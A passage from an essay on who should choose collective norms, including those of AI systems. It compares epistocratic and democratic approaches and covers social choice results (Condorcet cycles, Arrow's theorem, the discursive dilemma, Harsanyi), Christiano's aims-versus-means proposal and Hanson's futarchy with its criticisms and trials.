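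People can have reasons they don't care about, such as Annabel's reason to feed her child. So if the woman near Yellowstone really does know what is worth pursuing, her neighbours might act on their own reasons better by adopting her goals, even if they hate those goals. Raz's condition is met if they would do better by following her, but Estlund would ask whether they could reasonably refuse to recognise her expertise.

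Raz's view still gives someone who knows better less power than Plato gave philosophers, because it makes authority vary with the person and the subject. In one of his examples, a government's rules about drug safety may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist, though they bind most other people. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. In a 2006 article he added that people must be able to know who has authority over them, since they can't reliably benefit from guidance they have no grounds to trust. This brings his view somewhat closer to Estlund's, because nobody has found a dependable way to identify moral experts.

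The American philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's condition doesn't distinguish authority from good advice. Suppose you would save more for retirement by doing whatever your neighbour, an accountant, told you. You'd be silly to ignore her, but you wouldn't wrong her, and she couldn't demand that you obey. The objection seems right when a choice affects only you. It is less clearly right about a speed limit, because other people can demand that you drive safely, and the council may know better than you what speed is safe.

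### Authority and coercion

Steingrüber and Baum ask who should choose the norms that AI systems follow. An epistocratic approach leaves the choice to moral experts or their theories, while a democratic approach leaves it to the people the systems affect.

Steingrüber and Baum begin with the fact that reasonable people disagree about which values are correct, whether any values are correct independently of what people think, and how anyone could find out. They argue that if we could be certain that a system's norms were correct, this would justify imposing them. Since we can't be certain, we lack that justification. Supporters of democracy hope to provide a political one instead, that everyone affected had a say. Estlund would probably want more than correctness even from a company with excellent evidence for its norms, because qualified people might still doubt that the company was right.

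When people complain that experts would be "imposing values", they could be objecting to authority or to coercion. A teacher has authority over her pupils if her instructions give them reasons to act. A police officer who locks someone in a cell coerces him, limiting what he can do regardless of his reasons. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry with AI systems. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed stops its passenger from going faster without commanding her to slow down. Similarly, an AI assistant might refuse to buy meat without making any claim about what its user ought to eat.

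Such a refusal isn't always coercive. A vegan supermarket doesn't force anyone to give up meat, because its customers can shop elsewhere. Likewise, the people who chose the assistant's norms coerce its users only if those users have no reasonable alternative, for example because the assistant has become the standard way to buy food. Experts could therefore choose a system's norms without coercing anyone, if users can easily switch to a system with different ones. This is probably the most useful point in the paper. Governments are a harder case, because a driver who dislikes the county's speed limit can't switch to another council's limit on the same road.

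Experts might also be able to justify coercion without being certain about values. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have defended a rule for acting under moral uncertainty: work out how good each option is on each moral view, and weight the results by the probability that the view is correct. Suppose the designers of the only available assistant think there is a 30 percent chance that farm animals matter a great deal. If the animals do, blocking meat orders is worth 40. If they don't, it is worth −10, because it inconveniences people for nothing. The expected value of blocking is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × (−10) = 5, so under this rule the designers should block the orders. But a user who puts the chance at 10 percent gets 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × (−10) = −5. The rule turns a disagreement about values into one about probabilities, and someone still has to decide whose probabilities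 to use.

The democratic approach also has problems. People with very different values may agree only on norms that are too weak to regulate an AI system, and whoever strengthens those norms is imposing values again. Supporters of the approach also have to insist that coercion is wrong while stressing how uncertain everyone is about right and wrong. They can reply, correctly, that people are surer of some moral claims than of others, but experts can defend their own moral claims in the same way.

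Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be sufficient on its own. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation in at least some cases, and preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable. The advice about unavoidable systems follows directly from their analysis of coercion. The case for combining the approaches is weaker, because they show that each leaves questions unanswered, and a combination might leave the same ones unanswered. People can also disagree about which decisions the experts should make.

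### Unjust majorities and people without a vote

Equal votes don't prevent terrible decisions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that majorities have endorsed discrimination and that a legitimate process can produce a bad norm. They cite surveys in which most people in many countries reject homosexuality, and a 2023 report that 67 countries criminalize gay sex. They want AI systems to meet fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever their users prefer. It isn't clear that these standards would rule out the injustice, because a government can imprison gay people competently and honestly, under a clear law that it applies to everyone.

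Supporters of democracy usually answer with constitutional rights, some of which follow from their case for democracy. Like Schroeder, Christiano thinks majorities can't use their authority to deny citizens' equality. He thinks this limit protects the vote, liberal rights and a basic economic minimum, and that a democratic decision that violates them loses its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts these internal limits with external ones, which come from other values. For example, if a majority votes for an unjust war, citizens may have some reason to respect the vote, but the wrong done to foreigners can outweigh that reason.

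Someone has to interpret these rights, and if judges do it, a small group of highly educated people can overrule the public, which looks a lot like epistocracy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by majority vote. The best reply is probably that judges who don't have to win elections can more easily protect unpopular people. But this defends judges by their results, which means accepting that an equal vote isn't always what matters most.

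Rights may not help a group that loses every vote, as indigenous peoples often do. The majority might sincerely try to treat the group well but rely on the majority's own idea of what that means. Christiano thinks democracy has less authority over such a minority because its members can see that their interests keep losing out. On this view, Congress made the country more democratic when it returned the bison range to the Salish and Kootenai tribes, even though most voters lost control of the herd.

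Foreigners, children and future people have no vote. Giving a say to everyone affected by a decision would include far too many people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who buys a candy bar could have sent the money to a poor person in South Asia, so the purchase arguably affects that person. A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a government coerces or puts under duties. That leaves out Canadians who suffer from American acid rain, since the United States isn't ordering them to do anything. But Canada can negotiate with the United States, which gives Canadians some protection without American votes.

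Parents can speak for their children, who will get votes eventually. Future people have nobody with such an obvious reason to speak for them, and they can't negotiate with us. They will be able to repeal our laws but not undo our carbon emissions. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner to promote their interests, which seems better than nothing, but living people choose the commissioner. Epistocracy wouldn't solve the problem unless the experts happened to care more about the future than voters do.

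### Who chooses the procedure

Suppose the people of a new country disagree about whether to make decisions by majority vote, by a two-thirds vote or by asking philosophers. They could vote on it, but they would need a rule for counting that vote, then a way to choose that rule, and so on without end. They would also have to decide who may take part, but "the people" can't decide that until it is known who belongs to the people. Steingrüber and Baum raise a similar problem for AI systems. Any recognisably democratic procedure assumes, for instance, that votes should be free and equal, and some of the people it affects may reject that assumption.

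The framers of the US Constitution declared that it would take effect once conventions in nine states had ratified it, although the existing rules required all thirteen state legislatures to agree to any change. So if the Constitution is legitimate, it isn't because the framers followed the rules.

"Most people voted for majority rule" is a descriptive claim, so by Hume's law it doesn't entail that anyone ought to accept majority rule. A further vote would raise the same problem, so the justification has to rest on something other than a vote. Estlund relies on the acceptability requirement and Christiano on public equality. Epistocrats also need such a principle, because experts can't show that experts should rule just by giving that as their expert opinion.

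In *Instrumental Justifications of Popular Rule*, the political theorist Sean Ingham proposes a more practical test. Authority should go wherever an assembly of randomly selected citizens would place it, given reasonable beliefs about the consequences. He thinks of the people as an employer and officials as its agents, and takes the people's will to be whatever such an assembly decides, partly because majorities don't always have a coherent will. The assembly might keep some decisions for ordinary citizens and hand others to politicians or specialists, who would then have authority because a fair sample of the public would have given it to them.

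This answer is attractive, but two fair samples of citizens might choose different people to decide. If 52 percent of citizens want to leave a decision to experts, a random assembly of 99 will have a majority against doing so about a third of the time, even before its members try to persuade each other. Somebody must also decide who goes into the draw and which beliefs about the consequences are reasonable. The assembly could say who should set the county's speed limit, but a resident who thinks philosophers should decide would still want to know why she should accept the lottery.

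## What goes wrong when many people's values are combined

Suppose the resident accepts the lottery, and a randomly chosen assembly meets to set the county's goals. Even if every member knows exactly what she wants, there may be no answer to what the assembly as a whole wants.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Three members have to decide whether the county should spend some spare money on road safety, spend it on schools, or hand it back as lower taxes.

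| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Road safety | Schools | Lower taxes |
| Tom | Schools | Lower taxes | Road safety |
| Ruth | Lower taxes | Road safety | Schools |

Maya and Ruth prefer road safety to schools. Maya and Tom prefer schools to lower taxes. Tom and Ruth prefer lower taxes to road safety. Whichever option the county chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

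Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever runs the meeting. If the members vote on two options at a time and keep the winner, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who wants schools can start with road safety against lower taxes. Lower taxes win that vote and then lose to schools, although two of the three members prefer road safety to schools.

### Arrow's theorem

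Perhaps majority voting is just a bad method. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is much more general. He considered any rule that turns people's individual rankings into one ranking for the group, and he set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains in detail:

- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
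- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts that option higher.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

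Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions if there are at least three options.

*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a proof of Arrow's theorem that is easy to follow for three voters, say Maya, Tom and Ruth, who are never indifferent between options. When a rule combines their preferences to rank schools against lower taxes, it may use only which of the two each voter prefers. If all three agree, the rule adopts their shared preference. Otherwise, one person disagrees with the other two. D'Antoni shows that a rule that never produces a cycle has to treat every pair of options alike. Such a rule is therefore fully described by whether each voter wins when alone against the other two. With two possible answers for each of three people, there are eight rules to check.

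1. If nobody wins alone, this is majority rule, and the rankings in the table produce a cycle.
2. If everybody wins alone, the same rankings produce a cycle in the other direction.
3. If exactly two people win alone, say Maya and Tom, then Ruth gets the opposite of what she wants whenever the three disagree. Suppose they all prefer road safety to schools, but Maya puts lower taxes last, Tom puts them first and Ruth puts them in the middle. The rule has to rank road safety above schools, because everyone does. It goes against Ruth on the other two pairs, so it ranks schools above lower taxes and lower taxes above road safety, which is a cycle.
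4. If exactly one person wins alone, she also wins whenever somebody joins her, so she is a dictator.

The first three cases cover five of the eight rules. The other three are dictatorships, which never produce cycles, but Arrow's conditions exclude them. D'Antoni extends the proof to any larger number of voters.

### What the theorem leaves open

The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that results like Arrow's make it meaningless to speak of the will of the people. The theorem alone doesn't show this, because it proves only that no rule works for *every* possible set of rankings, and many sets cause no trouble. If Maya and Tom had the same ranking, for example, majority voting would reproduce it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, though someone still has to decide which two to offer.

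Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", so people can reject them. Independence is the most controversial. It would mean that the public's preference between Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election couldn't depend on where voters ranked Ralph Nader. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that Nader was a relevant alternative because he was on the ballot.

The best-known method that drops independence is the Borda count, named after a contemporary of Condorcet. With four options, a voter's first choice gets four points, her second three, and so on. Suppose Maya ranks road safety first, then schools, lower taxes and parks, while Tom and Ruth both put schools first and road safety second. Schools win by 11 points to 10. But if Maya falsely ranks schools last, they fall to 9 points and road safety wins. When someone pointed out that voters could manipulate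 the result this way, Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was for honest people.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting on yes-or-no questions can also go wrong if the questions are connected. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes an employee-owned company whose workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

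| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For each of the three conditions for giving up the pay rise, a majority of the employees thinks it has been met, yet every employee wants to keep the rise. They will therefore give it up if they vote on the conditions and act on the results, but keep it if they vote directly on the rise. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

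Inconsistency can also develop slowly. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend less on everything else. If the party won't borrow, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, but most members may oppose them, because some wanted only the tax cut and others only the extra defence spending.

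List and Pettit prove that in such cases no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent views that members might hold, gives every member's views the same weight, and treats every question in the same way. A group can avoid this problem by voting only on the reasons and letting them determine the conclusion. But people may disagree about which claims are the reasons. For example, an employee who is quite sure that the pay cut would be wrong might conclude that the danger can't be so serious. A government that asks citizens to vote on several goals and then works out what follows could also end up with a policy that nobody wants.

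### Why experts don't escape

D'Antoni's proof doesn't depend on who Maya, Tom and Ruth are, so it would apply equally to three professors of economics. People first noticed the discursive dilemma in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit also mention promotions committees and appointed boards. List's *Social Choice Theory* includes expert panels among the groups that need to reach coherent collective preferences or judgements.

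A single expert would never produce a majority cycle, but neither would a single randomly chosen citizen. A panel of experts may be less likely to cycle than the public if its members have similar values, but a panel of non-experts with similar values might have the same advantage.

One person can face a version of this problem. Suppose an official compares the three uses of the money by lives saved, fairness and cost, and between any two options prefers the one that does better on most criteria. If the three criteria produce the same rankings as Maya, Tom and Ruth's, her preferences will also go round in a circle. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to someone weighing moral values, because each value allows only one ranking of the options, whereas a voter might have had any ranking. This seems right, but the official still needs a way to weigh the criteria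 against each other.

### Putting the options in a line

Cycles can't occur if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose the assembly has to choose a speed limit of 30, 40 or 50. Maya wants 30 and prefers 40 to 50. Tom wants 40. Ruth wants 50 and prefers 40 to 30. A limit of 40 beats each of the others by two votes to one.

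These preferences are single-peaked: the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority voting always produces a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side of her as on the other. Exaggerating doesn't help anyone. If Ruth pretended to want a limit of 60, the median would still be 40.

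Black's result doesn't help with voters who don't fit the pattern. Ruth might rank the limits 50, 30, 40 because she thinks 40 is slow enough to be annoying but still too fast to save anybody. That isn't unreasonable, but if Tom's second choice is 50, the cycle returns. The assembly also can't always find a suitable line. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that when rankings form a cycle like the one about the budget, no line makes them single-peaked. If they were single-peaked, the middle option of the three would be nobody's last choice, but each use of the money is somebody's last choice.

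The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. The median is still 40 even if Maya's children walk along the road and Tom and Ruth just like to get home a few minutes earlier.

### Adding up how much people care

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A modest alternative is to let voters grade each option as, say, good, acceptable or terrible, and to rank the options by their middle grade. This meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow agreed that his theorem hadn't considered this possibility. But voters have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards might differ widely, a closely related theorem applies.

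The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem assumes that each person's ranking of gambles and the ranking of what is better overall both meet the conditions of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. It follows that a weighted sum of everyone's utilities gives the overall ranking.

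Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why, using an example in which someone divides fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can give each of them a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. Let V be the overall value of an outcome, with V = 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two gambles on a coin:

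1. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
2. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The gambles are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall. The value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes here, so

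> V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry)

For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *a* of a banana and otherwise a coconut. V(apple, coconut) is therefore *a* times V(banana, coconut). If we call V(banana, coconut) Ann's weight, *w*, and use *v* for Bob's weight, then

> V(apple, strawberry) = w × a + v × s

The theorem proves that such weights exist, but it doesn't determine what they are. Ann's weight is how good it would be, overall, for her to get her favourite fruit while Bob gets the one he likes least, so somebody has to make a moral judgement to set it.

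The weights can decide the result. Suppose the three members of the assembly have these utilities, which fit their original rankings:

| | Road safety | Schools | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ruth | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Total if Ruth counts double | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

There is no longer a cycle. Schools win if everyone has the same weight, and lower taxes win if Ruth counts double. Perhaps she should, because she is poor and a tax cut would matter far more to her than anything on the list matters to the others. We can't learn this from her choices between gambles, which determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between options on her own scale. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they treat the gap between Ruth's best and worst options as being as important as Maya's, even if one of them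 is desperate and the other hardly minds.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) discuss a broader criticism by the economist Amartya Sen, who thought Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics. A common worry is that the utilities in these theorems represent people's attitudes to gambles and may not measure how well their lives go.

Others reject Harsanyi's assumptions. Suppose there is one banana, and giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. His theorem implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made this sort of objection in 1967, and it is a strong one, at least if fairness is part of what makes an outcome good.

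### Leaving some options unranked

A group could also rank two options only when all its members agree on which is better. This avoids cycles, but in the budget example it leaves every pair unranked, because the members disagree about each one. The county would then presumably carry on as before, which favors people who prefer the status quo.

A less drastic idea is to compare every pair of options without requiring ties to carry over. Road safety could then tie with schools, and schools with lower taxes, without road safety tying with lower taxes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that, if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, every such rule lets some group get its way whenever its members agree, and lets each member veto any social preference that goes against her own. The group may be a small oligarchy, or it may include everybody, which gives every citizen a veto.

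List and Pettit describe how a group can answer connected yes-or-no questions consistently by accepting only claims with very wide support. With four questions, more than three quarters of the group must support a claim. In the company, only the refusal to give up the pay rise would pass. The employees would have a decision without an agreed reason for it, much like Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. That is fine for a single pay rise, but List and Pettit warn that most groups that required so much agreement would never get anything done.

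### How common cycles are

If every ranking were equally likely, three voters with three options would produce a cycle one time in 18, and the risk would rise with more voters or more options. But real preferences aren't random, and scholars disagree about how often they cycle. Riker thought cycles had affected important decisions in American history, including the one on the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in territory acquired from Mexico. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie re-examined this and other cases and argued that the cycles weren't real. Such disputes are hard to settle because votes seldom record people's full rankings, so historians have to reconstruct them.

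*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several authors who think that cycles are rare, but adds that the field as a whole hadn't yet accepted this. The paper's data support those authors. People ranked between three and five options on each of thirteen issues, before and after discussion. All 26 sets of rankings had an option that no other could beat by a majority. This is good evidence about short lists of options, but it may not apply to a real budget, which can be divided in thousands of ways.

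The data came from nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people receive balanced briefing papers and spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. To test whether discussion makes preferences more nearly single-peaked, List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing.

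The effect appeared only on issues that had received little or moderate public attention. There was no average increase on the three most prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy. Riker had expected discussion to help only with "issues of minor importance", but List and colleagues reply that a matter can be important without being in the news. Participants who knew more by the end moved 15 points towards a single line, compared with 5 for the rest, which suggests that they were learning about the issue as well as picking up cues from politicians. In New Haven, the organisers varied which of two topics each group discussed first, and the rise on tax sharing came mostly or entirely while groups were discussing it. This makes it much more likely that discussion caused the rise.

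Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues, but people agreed more about what they were disagreeing about, which is all that Black's theorem requires. Still, some people's views may not fit on a shared line. For example, a person who objects to tax sharing because she wants to abolish property taxes has no natural place on a line from local control to compulsory sharing.

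The majority's favourite changed on eight of the thirteen issues. In Australia in 1999, the participants first favoured a republic with a directly elected president, but ended up favouring one with a president appointed by parliament. The Australian public voted down that proposal in a referendum the same year.

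## Proposals to let the public set goals and specialists choose means

Arrow's theorem doesn't trouble Christiano much, because he thinks the point of democracy is to give citizens equal power over questions on which they disagree, not to discover a single will of the people. If majority preferences form a cycle, citizens have to find a fair way to deal with it. He worries more that voters don't know enough to use their power well, so he proposes that they choose society's goals and leave the means to people who know more.

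### Christiano's division of labour

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) describes citizens as "the choosers of the aims of society". These aims include outcomes, such as clean air, and procedural values, such as rights. Citizens also choose the trade-offs between aims, in enough detail to guide policy, but they may not choose aims that conflict with the equality on which democracy rests. Legislators, officials and experts then work out which laws would achieve the aims.

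Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, explains that voters would mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civic groups put together, rather than write out their own. A party that ignored what people cared about would eventually lose its supporters.

Christiano thinks citizens are competent to choose aims because they can understand their own interests and values without special training. Knowing which policies work takes an immense amount of social science, which most people don't have time to learn because they already have jobs. He accepts that some people think better about aims than others, but says there is no uncontroversial way to tell who they are. That is a good reason not to give the choice to anyone else, though it doesn't show that citizens will choose well.

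The obvious danger is that the experts will pursue aims of their own. Christiano relies on several safeguards:

- **Rival experts.** Specialists in universities, parties, interest groups and government check each other's work and can complain in public. If civil society is varied enough, no single school of thought should dominate.
- **Overlapping understanding.** An economist can explain a policy to an analyst, who can explain it to a politician or a journalist, who can explain it to voters. Hardly anyone follows the whole chain, but people at each link understand some of what their neighbours know.
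- **Scientific limits.** Experts can reject theories and aims that conflict with scientific findings, which keeps policy realistic but also gives them some influence over the aims.

*The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) calls this "reliability democracy" because it depends on procedures that tend to produce correct beliefs rather than on consensus. Christiano admits that choosing aims gives citizens only "incomplete" control unless they can be reasonably confident that the government is pursuing those aims. Citizens also need to see the results so they can rethink their aims, as Dewey and Lindblom would have expected.

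### Brennan's objections

In *Values-Only Voting?*, Brennan compares Christiano's citizens to the owner of a yacht, who tells the captain where to go and can fire him. The owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But suppose voters elect a Full Employment Party, and four years later unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in a terrible recession. To tell the difference, voters need the knowledge of social science that Christiano says they lack.

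Christiano can repeat his point that voters only need to rely on someone who knows more. A worker might rely on her union's economist. Christiano cites research suggesting that union members are better informed than other workers, and that politicians in districts with strong unions respond more equally to rich and poor.

This evidence suggests that voters can partly hold politicians to account, but it comes from ordinary elections, in which people vote on policies as well as aims. Brennan also says if citizens were good at choosing between experts, we probably wouldn't need Christiano's proposal, since they could use the same skill to choose policies. That seems partly right, although judging one party's record with a trusted adviser's help is easier than choosing a whole economic policy.

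Brennan doubts that citizens are competent to choose aims either. He argues that voters have as little incentive to think carefully about values as about facts, and reports that many students in introductory political philosophy can't grasp the basics even when their grades depend on it. The point about incentives is reasonable. The students' performance is weaker evidence, because someone can fail an exam on theories of justice and still know how much tax she would pay for shorter hospital waits.

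Drawing on Jamie Kelly's work on framing effects, Ivanković argues that whoever describes the options to citizens can influence which aims they choose. Leaving the choice of means to policy experts doesn't remove this problem. Ivanković wants democracies to recognise experts on how people choose as well. This might help, but those experts would also need oversight.

Brennan's best objection is that people can't sensibly choose aims without knowing what they would have to give up. A party may promise to protect the environment at the expense of growth, but a voter needs to know how much growth she would lose. Christiano's proposal could have experts estimate the trade-offs before citizens choose. The county's residents could then decide whether to exchange 300,000 hours of driving for four lives. This would work for a few large choices, but the experts would have to return to the public whenever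 the estimates changed much, and they would have a lot of influence over which options the public saw.

### Betting on the means

The American economist Robin Hanson would let people choose the means by betting money on the results. He calls this form of government futarchy in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). He thinks governments often adopt harmful policies even though some people know better. In *Futarchy*, he argues that we couldn't simply put those people in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A betting market pays anyone who can correct a mistaken price. He notes that such markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

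Futarchy would work like this:

1. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. It might start with national income and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment.
2. Someone proposes a policy.
3. Traders buy and sell contracts that will pay more if measured welfare turns out higher. There are two markets. One cancels its trades and refunds everyone if the policy fails, and the other does so if the policy passes.
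4. If the price in the market that assumes the policy will pass is clearly higher, the policy becomes law.
5. Officials later measure welfare and pay the holders of the remaining contracts.

Suppose the county uses betting markets to decide whether to lower its speed limit. The elected council scores the roads each year. The score starts at 1,000 and loses one point for every 10,000 hours people spend driving and 10 points for every death, so one death counts as much as 100,000 hours of driving. (In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson recommends one standard measure for most big decisions and special measures for decisions too small to affect it.) A contract pays $1 per point.

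| | Deaths | Hours of driving | Score if a death costs 10 points | Score if a death costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present limit | 20 | 5.0 million | 300 | 400 |
| Lower it | 16 | 5.3 million | 310 | 390 |

If traders expect these results, contracts cost about $310 in the market that assumes the lower limit and $300 in the other. The council has decided a gap of $5 is enough, so it lowers the limit. A trader who has studied a neighbouring county might expect the limit to save five lives instead of four, for a score of 320. She would buy at $310, which would push the price up. If she is right, she makes $10 per contract. If the limit saves only three lives, she loses $10, and if the council doesn't lower the limit, she gets her money back.

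If a death subtracts 5 points instead of 10, the same traders with the same beliefs will price the contracts at $390 and $400, and the limit will stay as it is. Futarchy therefore separates setting goals from choosing means, but only after the council has decided exactly how many points to subtract for a death.

### Whether values and beliefs come apart

In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), the economist Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's, wrote that he didn't think values and beliefs "can be so easily separated". He also thought democracy matters because it lets people express themselves and keeps up public morale. Hanson replied that he agreed democracy has these other functions and that he had never said the separation was easy.

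Choosing a good target can be hard. Suppose voters want the policy most likely to produce economic growth of at least 4 percent. A cautious policy would give steady growth of 2 percent. A reckless one has an even chance of 4 percent growth or a 3 percent slump. The reckless policy fits the voters' goal better because the cautious one never reaches 4 percent, even though the cautious policy's average growth is four times higher (2 percent compared with 0.5 percent).

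Hanson's design mostly avoids this, because its contracts pay according to how high welfare is, not whether it passes a threshold. But if the boom would bring 8 percent growth instead of 4, the gamble averages 2.5 percent and wins again. People who dread a slump would need a formula that counts losses more heavily than gains. They would have to decide in advance how averse to risk they are, what discount rate to use, and how much weight to give every other good in the formula.

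Sunil Suri, a critic of futarchy, doubted that a country could or should agree on one value to pursue. Hanson replied that anyone who wants to act consistently must combine all their values into a single scale. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports his claim if a country's preferences ought to meet the theorem's conditions. But a councillor with only a rough idea of what a life is worth can still make many decisions, and futarchy would require her to set an exact value before she has seen the options.

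Suri also invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it. Hanson replied that politicians already chase a measure, votes. That is fair, but voters can punish a government for damage that nobody had thought to measure. Under futarchy, the damage wouldn't count until representatives changed the formula.

### What the prices measure

Even with a perfect formula, the prices might not show what a policy causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that futarchy confuses correlation with causation. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, and trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps only a little. Similarly, the price of a contract that counts only if Tesla fires Elon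 Musk reflects what traders expect given that Tesla has fired him. If the firing would reveal that the chair of the board hated Musk enough to wreck the company, the price might be low even if a new chief executive would be an improvement.

In Dynomight's clearest example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. A contract on each coin pays $1 for heads, but the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Shortly before trading ends, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, A is flipped, and B's buyers get their money back. If it always lands heads, they get $1. Traders can therefore safely pay much more than 59 cents for B, even though A is more likely to land heads given what they know when they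 buy.

A user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this market in 2025. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price soon rose to about 90 percent.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that such prices are badly misleading, but said the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone uses that information to decide. He had discussed the problem in 1999 and suggested letting insiders trade and announcing decisions just before making them. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, "wait" can be one of the options. Making some decisions at random would also work, because a random choice gives no information about the decider's reasons.

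These remedies seem adequate for scheduled decisions that depend only on the market price. They are harder to apply when a board has private information and uses the price only as advice, and few governments would want to pass laws at random. In another reply, to Suri, Hanson argued that nobody needs to work out causes, because it is enough to pick the option with the highest expected utility. That is right only if expected utility measures what choosing the option would cause, which was the point in dispute.

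Refunds can also reward a trader for getting the worse policy adopted. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result of this kind by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a trader knows that the road score will be 310 with the lower limit and 300 with the present one, but contracts for the two trade at $309 and $270. She can make at most $1 on each contract for the lower limit. If she buys contracts for the present limit until their price reaches $310, paying $290 on average, the present limit stays and she makes about $10 on each. Other traders might stop her by selling, but only if they know enough and have time.

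### Trials

No country has adopted futarchy. Traders on Manifold used it to play rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who chose each move before betting opened. The traders won 4–3, but seven rounds are too few to show much skill, and nobody disputed the game's goal.

In 2025, Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, tested whether forecasters or its expert Grants Council would choose better projects to fund. It judged projects by how much the value of users' deposits in them grew over 84 days. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that deposits grew more in the forecasters' choices, but the difference came from one unusually successful project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked just below its cutoff. The forecasters also used play money, as Optimism acknowledged, so they lost no real money on bad guesses. A reply to *Futarchy v1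 Preliminary Findings* noted that the forecasters had predicted growth of about $239 million, while actual growth was $31 million.

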